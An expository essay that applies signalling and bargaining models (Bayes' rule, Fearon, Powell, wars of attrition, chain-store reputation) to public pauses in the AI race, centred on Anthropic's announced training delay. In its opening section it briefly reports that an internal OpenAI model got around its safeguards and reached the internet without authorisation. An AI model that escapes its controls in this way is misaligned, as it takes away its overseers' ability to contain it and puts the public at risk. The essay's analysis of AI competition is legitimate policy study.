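# Private resolve and signalling in races with incomplete information: when do public pauses reveal commitment?

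## What is a public pause, and what could it tell a rival?

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would spend the time on security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Some observers thought the company was accepting a real setback for the sake of safety, while others thought it had missed a deadline and was presenting the delay as a safety measure.

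When a state halts its weapons tests, its rivals have to guess whether it has changed its aims, run out of money or finished the series it had planned. Game theorists call such a contest a game of incomplete information, meaning that at least one player doesn't know something about another that affects its own best move. Political scientists have used these games mostly to explain crises, in which each side wants the other to back down. A race to build a hazardous technology is much like a crisis, because rivals compete for a prize and lose something by staying in. But the race also carries accident risk, the chance that racing itself causes a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever is ahead. This risk changes what an observer can infer when a competitor slows down.

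### What counts as a public pause

A public pause is an announced halt or slowdown by one competitor, made without a binding agreement with its rivals. A company that falls behind its plan without saying so has not made a public pause, since its rivals have no announcement to interpret. This definition is broader than Amodei's usage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable and argues for slowing down instead. The delay he announces in that essay is still a public pause under the definition used here.

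The definition sets no minimum size either. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared another of the company's measures, a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve future ones, to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A slowdown that small still counts as a public pause, but it would give a rival little reason to revise its opinion of the company.

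Several other acts can look like a pause in a headline. The easiest is to call for others to pause. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work, and that the heads of rival companies OpenAI and xAI agreed. Their agreement did not by itself stop any work. A company that is losing has at least as much reason to want a slower race as one that fears where the race leads. OpenAI has both called for restraint and halted work of its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. In September the company had lost time by delaying the training of its most powerful models, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached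 the internet without authorisation.

A conditional offer takes the form "we will slow down if you do". Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every other leading lab verifiably did the same. A critic on the blog Tech Trenches objected, in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, that the company would never have to keep this pledge because at least one lab would always refuse. The critic rightly admits that this proves nothing about intent. A competitor that sincerely fears an accident, but thinks that stopping alone would let someone more careless win, would make exactly this offer. So would a competitor that has no wish to stop and counts on a refusal. Until the others accept, an observer can't tell which kind of competitor made the offer. As the critic notes in a later post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, the November delay came without any condition about rivals, but Anthropic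 alone decides when to end it.

With a delayed release, a company keeps building but holds back the finished product. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that flag harmful use, improved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count such holds as pacing, because capabilities inside the lab keep growing at the same speed. It adds that labs trailing the leader learn from its released models, for instance by training on their output, so an American lab that withholds its models for an extra six months may also deprive Chinese labs of about six months of fresh material. On that argument, a delayed release can protect a lead. Amodei, however, wrote that Anthropic probably gave up a large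 part of a lead of several months when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. The disagreement may depend on whether one measures a lead by what a lab has built or by what it has released, and on which rival one has in mind.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States publicly pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The order matters for judging motives because a country that pauses before any treaty exists has no promise of anything in return. Under a treaty, a country may stop because of the penalties, and even a government with no interest in safety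 would sign if it valued its rival's halt more than its own progress.

Real announcements combine these acts. Anthropic's announcement included a public pause and a call for legislation, and it came with a delayed release, so a rival had to work out what the company had given up by doing each.

### Private information, types and signals

A rival has to interpret a public pause because it cannot see the private information behind it. Private information is what a competitor knows, about itself or about the danger, that its rivals cannot observe directly. For an AI company, this includes how good its unreleased models are, whether work is on schedule, what the latest safety tests found, and how much of its lead its leaders would actually give up to avoid a disaster. Models are eventually released and test results sometimes leak, but willingness to give up a lead is harder to determine, because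 it may not be written down anywhere and the leaders themselves may not know it until they have to choose.

Theorists usually summarise a competitor's private information as its type, a hidden trait that others try to infer. The simplest models have two types, committed and uncommitted. Actual companies are harder to classify. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A two-type model omits these variations but keeps the question a rival has to answer before it moves, which is whether the competitor would accept a competitive disadvantage for safety.

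A signal is any act from which others infer something about the sender's type. Not all signals are intentional, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

Suppose a tenant is looking at flats in July and wants to know which will be warm in January. Each landlord knows whether their own flat is warm, but nearly every landlord says that it is, so the tenant learns nothing from hearing it. Types, here landlords with warm flats and landlords with draughty ones, pool when they act alike and so reveal nothing. Then one landlord offers to include the heating in the rent. This promise is cheaper for the owner of a well-insulated flat than for the owner of a draughty one, so most of the landlords who make it have warm flats. Types separate when they act differently and so reveal themselves. The offer is a costly signal because a landlord with a draughty flat would find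 it expensive to copy.

Separation is seldom complete. Some old buildings have one boiler and one meter, so their landlords include heating in the rent because they can't divide the bill. A tenant who knows this will still favour a flat with heating included, but with less confidence than before. Similarly, some public pauses happen for reasons unrelated to resolve.

### Why one act supports opposite readings

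A public pause is hard to interpret because it can reflect two different traits. Resolve to race is how much risk or loss a competitor will accept in order to win. Commitment to restraint is how much competitive loss it will accept in order to lower the risk of an accident. The two traits can vary independently. A company's leaders may badly want to be first and still be willing to lose months for fear of a catastrophe. Another company may have little interest in racing and no particular concern about safety.

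In a crisis, it is fairly simple to infer a government's resolve from its withdrawal. Suppose two governments mobilise over a strip of territory, each hoping the other will withdraw. Mobilising costs money and risks war, and a government that values the territory highly or fears war little will hold out longer. If one withdraws, the other concludes that its rival's resolve was low. The government that withdrew cannot change this conclusion by explaining that it dreaded war, because low resolve in a crisis means being unwilling to run that risk. Its opponent takes the territory and may well push harder next time.

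Now suppose the contest is a race with accident risk. Two competitors may announce a halt for different reasons and look the same from outside. A competitor near the front that slows down to reduce a danger its rivals share is strongly committed to restraint, because it gives up something it might have won. One that stops because it expects to lose anyway gives up very little and has low resolve to race.

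Reactions to Anthropic's delay divided along this line. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) listed the delay as one of several costly actions, including a transfer of researchers from capabilities to safety work. An X user quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) claimed that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule, that it had presented the delay as moral restraint, and that it wanted a legal speed limit so that competitors would have to wait for it to catch up. The X user offered no evidence that the company was behind, but the start date of a training run is consistent with either explanation.

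A rival's best response to a pause depends on why the competitor paused. If the competitor has low resolve, the rival can press on, since it is now closer to winning. If the competitor is committed, the rival could pause too and make both of them safer, with little fear that the competitor will then sprint ahead. The competitor may also have learned something alarming about the technology, as OpenAI had before its September delay. A rival building similar systems would then have reason to worry about its own work, whatever it thought of the competitor's resolve. A rival that mistakes low resolve for commitment may stop for a competitor that would never have stopped for it. The opposite mistake would lead it to speed up toward the danger the competitor was trying to reduce.

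### How far a pause should move a rival's beliefs

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the competitor is committed divided by the probability that it is uncommitted. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a committed competitor would pause divided by the probability that an uncommitted one would. With C for committed, U for uncommitted and a vertical bar for "given", the rule reads:

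P(C | pause) / P(U | pause) = [P(C) / P(U)] × [P(pause | C) / P(pause | U)]

The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the ordinary form. The probability of being committed, given a pause, is P(C) × P(pause | C) divided by the overall probability of a pause. The expression for the uncommitted type has the same divisor. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels that divisor, so a rival doesn't have to estimate how common pauses are in general.

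Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its competitor is committed, and that a committed competitor would pause with probability 60 per cent and an uncommitted one with probability 15 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a pause moves the odds of commitment from 1:4 to 1:1, and the rival should now put the chance of commitment at 50 per cent. Out of a hundred such competitors, twenty are committed and twelve of those pause; eighty are uncommitted and twelve of those pause too. Half of the twenty-four that pause are therefore committed. Of the seventy-six that carry on, eight are committed, so a rival that sees no pause should lower its estimate to a little over 10 per cent.

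The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If they were 6 per cent and 1.5 per cent, pauses would be ten times rarer, but each would be just as strong as evidence. If both types paused 60 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the rival would still put the probability of commitment at 20 per cent. A rival learns nothing from a pause that every type would make, however dramatic the announcement. At the other extreme, if no uncommitted competitor would ever pause, a single pause would prove that a competitor was committed.

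The observer's conclusion depends as much on the starting odds as on the likelihood ratio. An observer who started at odds of 1 to 99 and accepted the same likelihood ratio of 4 would end at 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 per cent. This probably explains some of the disagreement over Anthropic. The critic at Tech Trenches, who claims to have heard the same thing from AI developers since 2019, had no reason to reach the same conclusion as the company's admirers, even if they agreed on how strong the evidence from a six-week delay was.

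A third type of competitor is needed to capture the ambiguity between weakness and commitment. Suppose that twenty of the eighty uncommitted competitors have fallen behind and have low resolve to race, and that they pause 60 per cent of the time, as often as the committed do. The other sixty are strong and never pause. The totals are unchanged, with twelve committed and twelve uncommitted competitors pausing. A rival that sees a pause can now rule out a strong, uncommitted competitor. However, the odds of commitment against weakness remain even, at 20 to 20 before the announcement and 12 to 12 after it.

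Nobody can get these percentages by counting how often each type pauses, because public pauses are too rare and their motives too disputed. A rival has to estimate them from what each type would gain and lose by stopping. Two observers who see those incentives differently can therefore both apply the rule correctly and still disagree about the same announcement.

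## Why do models with complete information predict no standoff?

Game theorists often study a model with complete information, in which every player knows what the others can do and how much each outcome is worth to them, before they add private information. The best-known models with complete information have no standoff, meaning a period in which both sides keep accepting losses or risks while each waits for the other to give way. If both sides can work out who would eventually give way, that side has no reason to wait. This argument holds only if other conditions are also met, and a technology race fails to meet several of them.

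### Fearon's bargaining range

Because war is destructive, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war produces. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) took this as the central puzzle about war between rational states. An explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement that both preferred to fighting, not just that one side expected to gain from the war.

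Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of taking all of it, and the fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any division that gives it at least 0.5. B will accept any division that leaves it at least 0.3, so A can get up to 0.7. Both sides therefore do better than war under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs are c_A and c_B, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the range is wider when war is more destructive.

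Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of A's winning, neither may prefer a gamble to receiving its average value for certain, and the prize must be divisible. The third assumption looks doubtful in a race, since two companies can't both be first. Fearon thought that true indivisibility was rare, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a lottery is better for both sides than fighting even when the prize is truly indivisible. A lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. This holds even for leaders who like to gamble, because the lottery offers the same gamble as the war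 without the destruction. The hard part is getting the loser of the draw to hand over the prize.

The range can disappear if the sides disagree about the odds. If B puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while A still puts its own at 0.6, B wants at least 0.6 and A at least 0.5, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Fearon argued that two rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate, so this disagreement requires private information. It also requires a reason why the governments don't tell each other what they know. Fearon's answer was that each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight to get a better deal.

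A settlement also depends on whether the sides can make offers. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models a dispute with complete information in which a challenger can only challenge or not, and a defender can only give way or fight. Suppose, ignoring the ordinary losses of war, that the asset is worth 10 to each side, that each has an even chance of winning a conventional war, and that the war has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange in which each side loses 100. Fighting is then worth about 2.9 to each side (0.98 × 5 − 2) and giving way is worth nothing, so they fight even though neither has misjudged anything.

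### Brinkmanship

Two states that can destroy each other cannot credibly threaten to start an all-out war on purpose. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) proposed that they can still make a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can mobilise forces or begin a limited war, which raises the probability that events will get out of control and end in all-out war. Since both states would suffer, each such step puts pressure on both. In brinkmanship, the two sides raise this shared risk until one backs down or all-out war breaks out.

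Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, compares brinkmanship to an unusual auction. The bids are levels of risk, and the higher bidder takes the prize. But both sides run the risk set by the lower bid, because the contest stops when the lower bidder quits.

How much risk is the prize worth? Suppose a side could be sure of winning by running a risk r of disaster. Staying in would give it (1 − r) × win + r × disaster, and backing down would give it the value of quitting. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the largest risk that it would run:

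largest risk = (win − quit) / (win − disaster)

Powell defines resolve as the highest risk of disaster a side will accept rather than quit. Suppose winning is worth 10 to each side and quitting is worth 0. If disaster is worth −90 to A, A will accept a risk of at most 10/100, or 10 per cent. If disaster is worth only −40 to B, B will accept up to 10/50, or 20 per cent. Resolve also depends on how bad it is to quit. If quitting were worth −10 to A instead of 0, A would also accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

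If both sides know all of these figures, A knows that B will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent and that it won't go that far itself. If A stays in until the risk reaches 5 per cent and then quits, it ends with either nothing or a disaster, for an average payoff of −4.5. If it quits at the start, it gets 0. So A quits at the start or never challenges B, and there is no crisis. Powell adds that the sides don't need the exact figures, as long as both know which of them is more resolute.

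### Delay without secrets

Powell treats the largest risk each side will accept as the point at which it will stop. But a side can't undo the risk it has already survived by quitting, so it weighs only future risk and faces much the same choice at every moment. If B became convinced that A would never quit, B would do best to quit immediately, even though B is more resolute. Complete information doesn't by itself rule out this outcome.

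Brinkmanship is a form of the war of attrition, a game in which both sides suffer losses while they stay in and the last to quit takes the prize. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) worked out all of the game's equilibria, the pairs of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In some equilibria, one side quits at once. Under certain conditions, there is also a continuum of equilibria in which both sides quit at random times, so a standoff can occur even though neither side has private information.

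Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 per cent for every week that the crisis lasts. A will decide at random whether to quit only if waiting another week is exactly as good as quitting now. By waiting, A loses an average of 1 per cent of 90, or 0.9, and gains 10 if B quits that week, so B must quit with a probability of about 9 per cent a week. B loses an average of only 0.4 by waiting, so A must quit with a probability of about 4 per cent a week. Out of every 14 such crises, B quits first in about nine, A quits first in four and one ends in disaster. A's average result is (9 × 10 − 90)/14, which is zero, and B's is (4 × 10 − 40)/14, also zero. Both have run a 7 per cent risk of disaster and are on average no better off than if they had quit at the start. The biologist John Maynard Smith had found something similar for animals that compete by waiting. In Nalebuff and Riley's (1985) restatement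 of his result, the losses from waiting equal, on average, the value of the prize.

In this equilibrium B, which will run twice as much risk as A, quits more than twice as often. Each side's rate of quitting has to keep the other side indifferent, so it depends on the other side's payoffs, not its own. An observer who took B's withdrawal as a sign of lower resolve would therefore rank the two sides in the wrong order. Hendricks and colleagues note that some theorists would discard the random equilibria and keep the ones in which one side quits at once.

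The conditions that random quitting needs are a better reason to doubt it than its oddity. It is most likely to be an equilibrium when the contest has no fixed end or the two sides are identical. With a known final date, in most economic examples it is an equilibrium only if both sides reach, at exactly the same moment, the point after which they would rather hold on to the end than quit. Hendricks and colleagues cite a model of a patent race in which the firms' unequal returns rule this out. If B reaches that point before A does, A knows that B will never quit afterwards, so A quits as soon as B gets there. B foresees this, so it won't quit shortly before that point either, which gives A a reason to quit earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment, so A quits at the start.

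Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) obtain a similar result without a final date in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*. In their model, payoffs during the contest vary randomly and the two sides receive different payoffs for quitting. If each side's plan depends only on current conditions, there is no equilibrium in which the sides quit at random. AI companies are unequal and their prospects change from month to month, so random quitting is probably a poor explanation of why two of them keep racing.

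### Promises that neither side can keep

A more serious objection, which Powell raised in a 2006 article, is that private information explains some wars poorly. In the 1930s Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to find out. By 1939 British leaders were much surer, and they went to war because they would not concede what he wanted. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually had a good idea of each other's strength and resolve.

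Powell therefore studies conflict between sides that know everything about each other but can't bind themselves to a deal. Suppose now that the prize is worth 1 a year for ten years, with no discounting. A war gives the winner the prize for the remaining years but destroys a tenth of its value. A would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.6 from next year on.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 a year, or 6.3 over the ten years. If it waits, A can give it at most the entire prize this year, worth 1. From next year A can secure 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 a year by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and B can get at most 0.46 a year for the remaining nine years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 5.14 to B, so B attacks. A would gladly promise B 0.65 a year for all ten years, since that would leave A with 0.35 a year instead of the 0.27 it can expect from a war now. But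 B knows that A will want to take the promise back once it is stronger.

In general, fighting follows when the rising side's guaranteed payoff grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could secure by fighting now. In the example, A could secure 2.7 by fighting this year and 4.86 by fighting next year. That growth of 2.16 exceeds the surplus, which is 10 − 2.7 − 6.3, or 1. If A's strength had grown more slowly, B could have kept the peace by accepting a series of small losses.

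Fearon had already described this problem, and another that arises when it pays to strike first. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a shoot-out, yet neither can promise not to shoot the other in the back. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 1 and costs of 0.1 each, suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will keep the peace only if it has at least 0.65, and B only if A has at most 0.55. Both still prefer some divisions to an open fight, but no division keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubted that the advantage is often large enough to rule out every deal, since even the leaders of July 1914, who believed strongly in striking first, didn't reason that it was. More often it probably just narrows the range of deals that would hold.

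Both problems explain why two competitors might keep racing with full knowledge of each other, but neither produces a standoff in the strict sense, because neither competitor is waiting for the other to give way. A company that is behind might stop in return for a share of the leader's future profits, but it would have to trust the leader to pay once the leader no longer needed its cooperation. If one company could restart in secret and gain a large lead, a mutual pause would have the same weakness as the gunslingers' peace. An observer who sees both companies keep racing therefore can't conclude that either has underestimated the other.

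### Which conditions a technology race breaks

Two results hold despite these objections. When the sides can bargain, complete information leads to an immediate settlement if they can divide the prize or draw lots for it, and if each can trust the other to keep the deal. When they can only hold on or quit, complete information prevents a standoff if something rules out random quitting. A further condition, such as a known final date or a shared expectation that the less resolute side will yield, has to determine which side quits.

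A technology race violates the condition about promises almost by definition, since a competitor that pauses publicly has no binding agreement with its rivals. A government could enforce a bargain between two companies under its own laws, but no authority could do the same for the United States and China. The balance of power may also shift quickly if a lead in one generation of a technology helps a competitor build the next, which would make promises about the future harder to believe.

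The war of attrition also assumes that at any moment a side would rather outlast its rival than quit. Hendricks and colleagues discuss a model of firms adopting a new technology in which this is false at first, because each firm wants to move before the other. Later, each prefers to let the other go first. Brinkmanship models also assume that the danger ends when one side backs down. In a dangerous race, a competitor that leaves can still suffer from an accident its rival causes, so its payoff from quitting is not a safe 0 and the formula for the largest risk doesn't carry over unchanged.

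Finally, the competitors don't know each other's payoffs. If they did, a public pause could still change a rival's plans by slowing the competitor that paused, but it could not change the rival's beliefs about that competitor's payoffs. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause partly to show China that it is serious makes sense only if China is unsure how serious the United States is.

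## How does private resolve create a standoff, and what does quitting reveal?

In brinkmanship with complete information, the less resolute side backs down at the start because it knows it is less resolute. If each side knows only its own resolve, both may think the other will probably give way, and both may stay in. Powell concludes that brinkmanship crises occur only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain a standoff, since the sides could end the uncertainty by telling each other how much they would bear.

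### Why a side can't simply announce its resolve

Fearon's two conditions, private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, can together lead to war, as an example shows. In the earlier dispute, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side's costs were 0.1, so B would let A have up to 0.7 of the prize rather than fight. Now suppose B's costs may instead be 0.3, in which case B would let A have up to 0.9, and only B knows which is true. A could demand 0.7, which B would accept in either case. But if A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's costs are high, a demand of 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A. So A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war, even though the two sides agree about who would probably win.

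A would do better still if it could ask B about its costs and believe the answer. But if B's costs are high, it keeps 0.3 if it persuades A that they are low and only 0.1 if it admits the truth. B would therefore give the same answer whatever its costs, and A would learn nothing. Fearon showed that if announcements are free, and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A will make the same demand whatever B announces. German leaders in 1914 could likewise have asked whether Britain and Russia would fight, but they would have had little reason to believe the replies.

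Whether A's demand leads to war depends on costs that only B can see, so the outcome looks like chance to an outsider. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

A state therefore needs a costly signal. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and making a public threat that would embarrass leaders if they backed down. Such acts may raise the risk of war, so a state may have to accept that risk to show its resolve.

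Words alone can sometimes convey resolve. Trager showed in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat may be informative even when making it requires no sacrifice, because it can change how other states see the sender's intentions, and a state with little resolve won't take that risk. Trager argues in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that a large demand can also show resolve. Austria once demanded so much of Piedmont that it gave up a smaller concession Piedmont would have made much more readily, so Piedmont could infer that Austria was prepared to fight for the rest. A company that says it will never slow down gives up much less, and every company would like its rivals to believe it won't slow down, whether or not that is true.

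### When each side quits

In the war of attrition with private values, a side can show resolve only by staying in the contest and bearing the losses that come with it. Levin (2004) sets out the standard version in *Wars of Attrition*. Each of two sides knows its own value for the prize, v, and treats its rival's value as an independent draw from the same distribution. Each side loses 1 per unit of time until one quits and the other takes the prize.

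A solution is a rule, t(v), for when a side with value v quits. If one side follows the rule, the other must not gain by departing from it. A side that values the prize more has more to gain from waiting another moment, so t(v) rises with v. A side that values the prize at 0 quits at the start.

Consider a side at the moment when the rule tells it to quit. Waiting a little longer costs 1 per unit of time and may win it the prize, if the rival quits in the meantime. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, the side would stay. If it were smaller, the side should already have left. So at that moment:

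v × (rival's quitting rate) = 1

The rival's quitting rate depends on the rule as well. Let F(v) be the probability that a side's value is below v, and f(v) the density at v. By time t(v), every rival with a value below v has gone, which leaves a share of 1 − F(v). The next to go are those with values between v and v + dv. They make up f(v)dv / (1 − F(v)) of the rivals that remain, and they leave over a period of t′(v)dv. Dividing that share by that period gives a quitting rate of f(v) / [(1 − F(v)) t′(v)]. Substituting this into the condition above gives:

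t′(v) = v f(v) / (1 − F(v))

If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, f(v) = 1 and F(v) = v, so t′(v) = v / (1 − v). Integrating from t(0) = 0 gives:

t(v) = −v − ln(1 − v)

| Value of the prize to a side | Time at which it quits | Rival's quitting rate at that time | Average value of a rival still in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 0.875 |
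| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 0.95 |

At time 0.19, a side with a value of 0.5 expects to gain 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit of time by waiting, which exactly covers the cost. A side with a value of 0.9 expects to gain 1.8, so it stays. The rival's quitting rate falls as the rival holds out, and at time 1.40 waiting is no longer worthwhile for the side with a value of 0.9 either.

The standoff is wasteful even though neither side has made a mistake. On average, the two sides together lose a third of a unit, which is half of what the prize is worth to the winner. They would avoid this loss if they could compare values at the start and give the prize to the side with the higher value, but each would then have a reason to overstate how much it values the prize.

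### What a rival learns by waiting

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, describe each side in the contest as screening the other by refusing to concede. At the start, each side estimates its rival's value at 0.5 on average. If neither has quit by time 0.19, each knows that the other's value lies between 0.5 and 1, and raises its estimate to 0.75. The estimate keeps rising as long as neither side concedes.

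Quitting reveals much more. Since each value has its own quitting time, anyone who knows the rule can work out the value from the time. A side that quits at 0.19 values the prize at 0.5, and one that quits at 1.40 values it at 0.9. The winner reveals less, because the loser learns only that the winner values the prize more.

To work backwards in this way, an observer has to know which rule the sides are following, and many rules are possible. Nalebuff and Riley found that the game generally has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, in which two sides with the same value behave differently because both expect one of them to be tougher. In one equilibrium that Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero plot for uniform values, a side with a value of 0.5 holds on until 0.29 if both sides expect it to be tougher, but only until 0.12 if they expect the other to be. If the side expected to be tougher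 quits at 0.12, its value is 0.33, whereas the same quitting time under the symmetric rule would indicate a value of 0.41. So even in this simple game, an observer who misjudges what the sides expect of each other will misjudge the value of the side that quits.

More competitors can prolong the wait. Levin gives the example of penguins that stand at the water's edge until one jumps in and the others can see whether there are sharks. When one concession benefits everyone else, each competitor has several rivals who might concede first. With five competitors instead of two, a competitor with a value of 0.5 holds on four times as long, until time 0.77.

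### When waiting risks a disaster

In brinkmanship, the sides risk disaster by waiting, and the risk rises the longer they wait. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) give each side a payoff of 0 if disaster comes first, 1 if it concedes and 1 + v if its rival does. Neither side knows how far they can escalate before disaster strikes, and a concession ends the danger for both. Sorokin and Winter show that if one measures escalation by the accumulated hazard of disaster instead of by time, the solution is the same as in the ordinary war of attrition.

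If the accumulated hazard is H, the probability that disaster has not yet happened is e^(−H). A side with a value of 0.5 concedes at a hazard of 0.19, so it runs a total risk of about 18 per cent if its rival doesn't concede first. A side with a value of 0.9 will go to 1.40, a total risk of about 75 per cent. Yet the largest risk it would accept at the start, in a single gamble for certain victory, is only 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent. It reaches 75 per cent in small steps, because at each step the risk it has already survived no longer counts. Only a rival with a value above 0.9 can push it that far, and when values are uniformly distributed, 87 per cent of these crises end in a concession before any disaster.

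This figure doesn't depend on how quickly escalation becomes dangerous. If each step carries more risk, both sides concede after fewer steps, and the total risk they run stays the same. Sorokin and Winter therefore doubt that hotlines or better early warning will make a peaceful end more likely by slowing the build-up of risk, though these may help in other ways.

A crisis can be more dangerous without private resolve than with it. If both sides' values were known to be exactly 0.5 and both quit at random, 80 per cent of crises would end before disaster. More crises end peacefully when each side privately knows its own value, because there is a good chance that at least one has little to gain and leaves early. The difference grows with the stakes. If values range from 0 to 10, 53 per cent of crises end peacefully when each side knows its own value, compared with 29 per cent when each knows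 only the average.

In this equilibrium, the more resolute side always prevails unless disaster strikes first, but that result is not general. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the most resolute state may lose, and that greater resolve may even make a state less likely to prevail and worse off on average. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, found nearly the opposite for a broad class of games they call contests of nerves, in which more resolved actors run more risk and do better on average. This is because a type of state that minds disaster less than another, but is otherwise identical, can copy whatever the other does and do at least as well. Powell's reversals presumably come from comparing crises in which the rival's beliefs also differ, so the rival may act differently and a more resolute state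 can't count on getting the same result by copying a less resolute one.

Kenkel and Schram also describe an exception, in which a defender chooses between a mild measure with a 5 per cent risk of war and a strong one with a 20 per cent risk. Carrying out the mild measure lowers the payoff of the more resolute type of defender by 0.1 and that of the less resolute type by 0.45. For the strong measure, the reductions are 0.4 and 0.5. After allowing for the risk and what each measure achieves, the resolute type gets 0.275 from the mild measure and 0.18 from the strong one, while the less resolute type gets −0.085 and 0.04. The resolute type therefore chooses the mild measure and the less resolute type chooses the strong one, so an opponent would be wrong to interpret the mild measure as weakness.

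A challenger's restraint may also reflect a belief that its opponent is likely to be more resolute. In Powell (2015), *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, a challenger can bring more military power to bear only by accepting more risk, and it uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute of the two.

### Obstinate types

In the games above, every side has a point at which it gives up. The analysis changes if there is even a small chance that a side never will. Reinhard Selten's chain-store game shows why. A chain store faces a series of local competitors, each of which decides in turn whether to enter its town's market. Fighting an entrant costs the store more than sharing the market with it. If everyone knows this, the store won't fight the last competitor, because there is nobody left to deter. It then has no reputation to protect when it faces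 the second-to-last, so it won't fight that one either. The same reasoning applies back to the first competitor, so every competitor enters.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a little uncertainty about the store's payoffs, such as a slight chance that the store is obstinate and always fights. Suppose a competitor gains 1 by entering if the store gives way and loses 1 if it fights, and the store gains more from deterring a competitor than it loses from a fight. The last competitor then stays out if it thinks the store is more than 50 per cent likely to be obstinate.

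An ordinary store can exploit this. When it faces the second-to-last competitor, it fights just often enough that a fight raises the estimated chance of obstinacy to 50 per cent. If the estimate was 25 per cent beforehand, the competitor can expect a fight half the time, counting both kinds of store, so an estimate above 25 per cent is enough to keep it out. Each further competitor halves the required chance again. With ten left, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep the next one out. If the chance is two in a thousand, an ordinary store would be certain to fight a competitor that entered anyway. Samuelson notes in lecture slides that this deterrence lasts for almost all of a long game.

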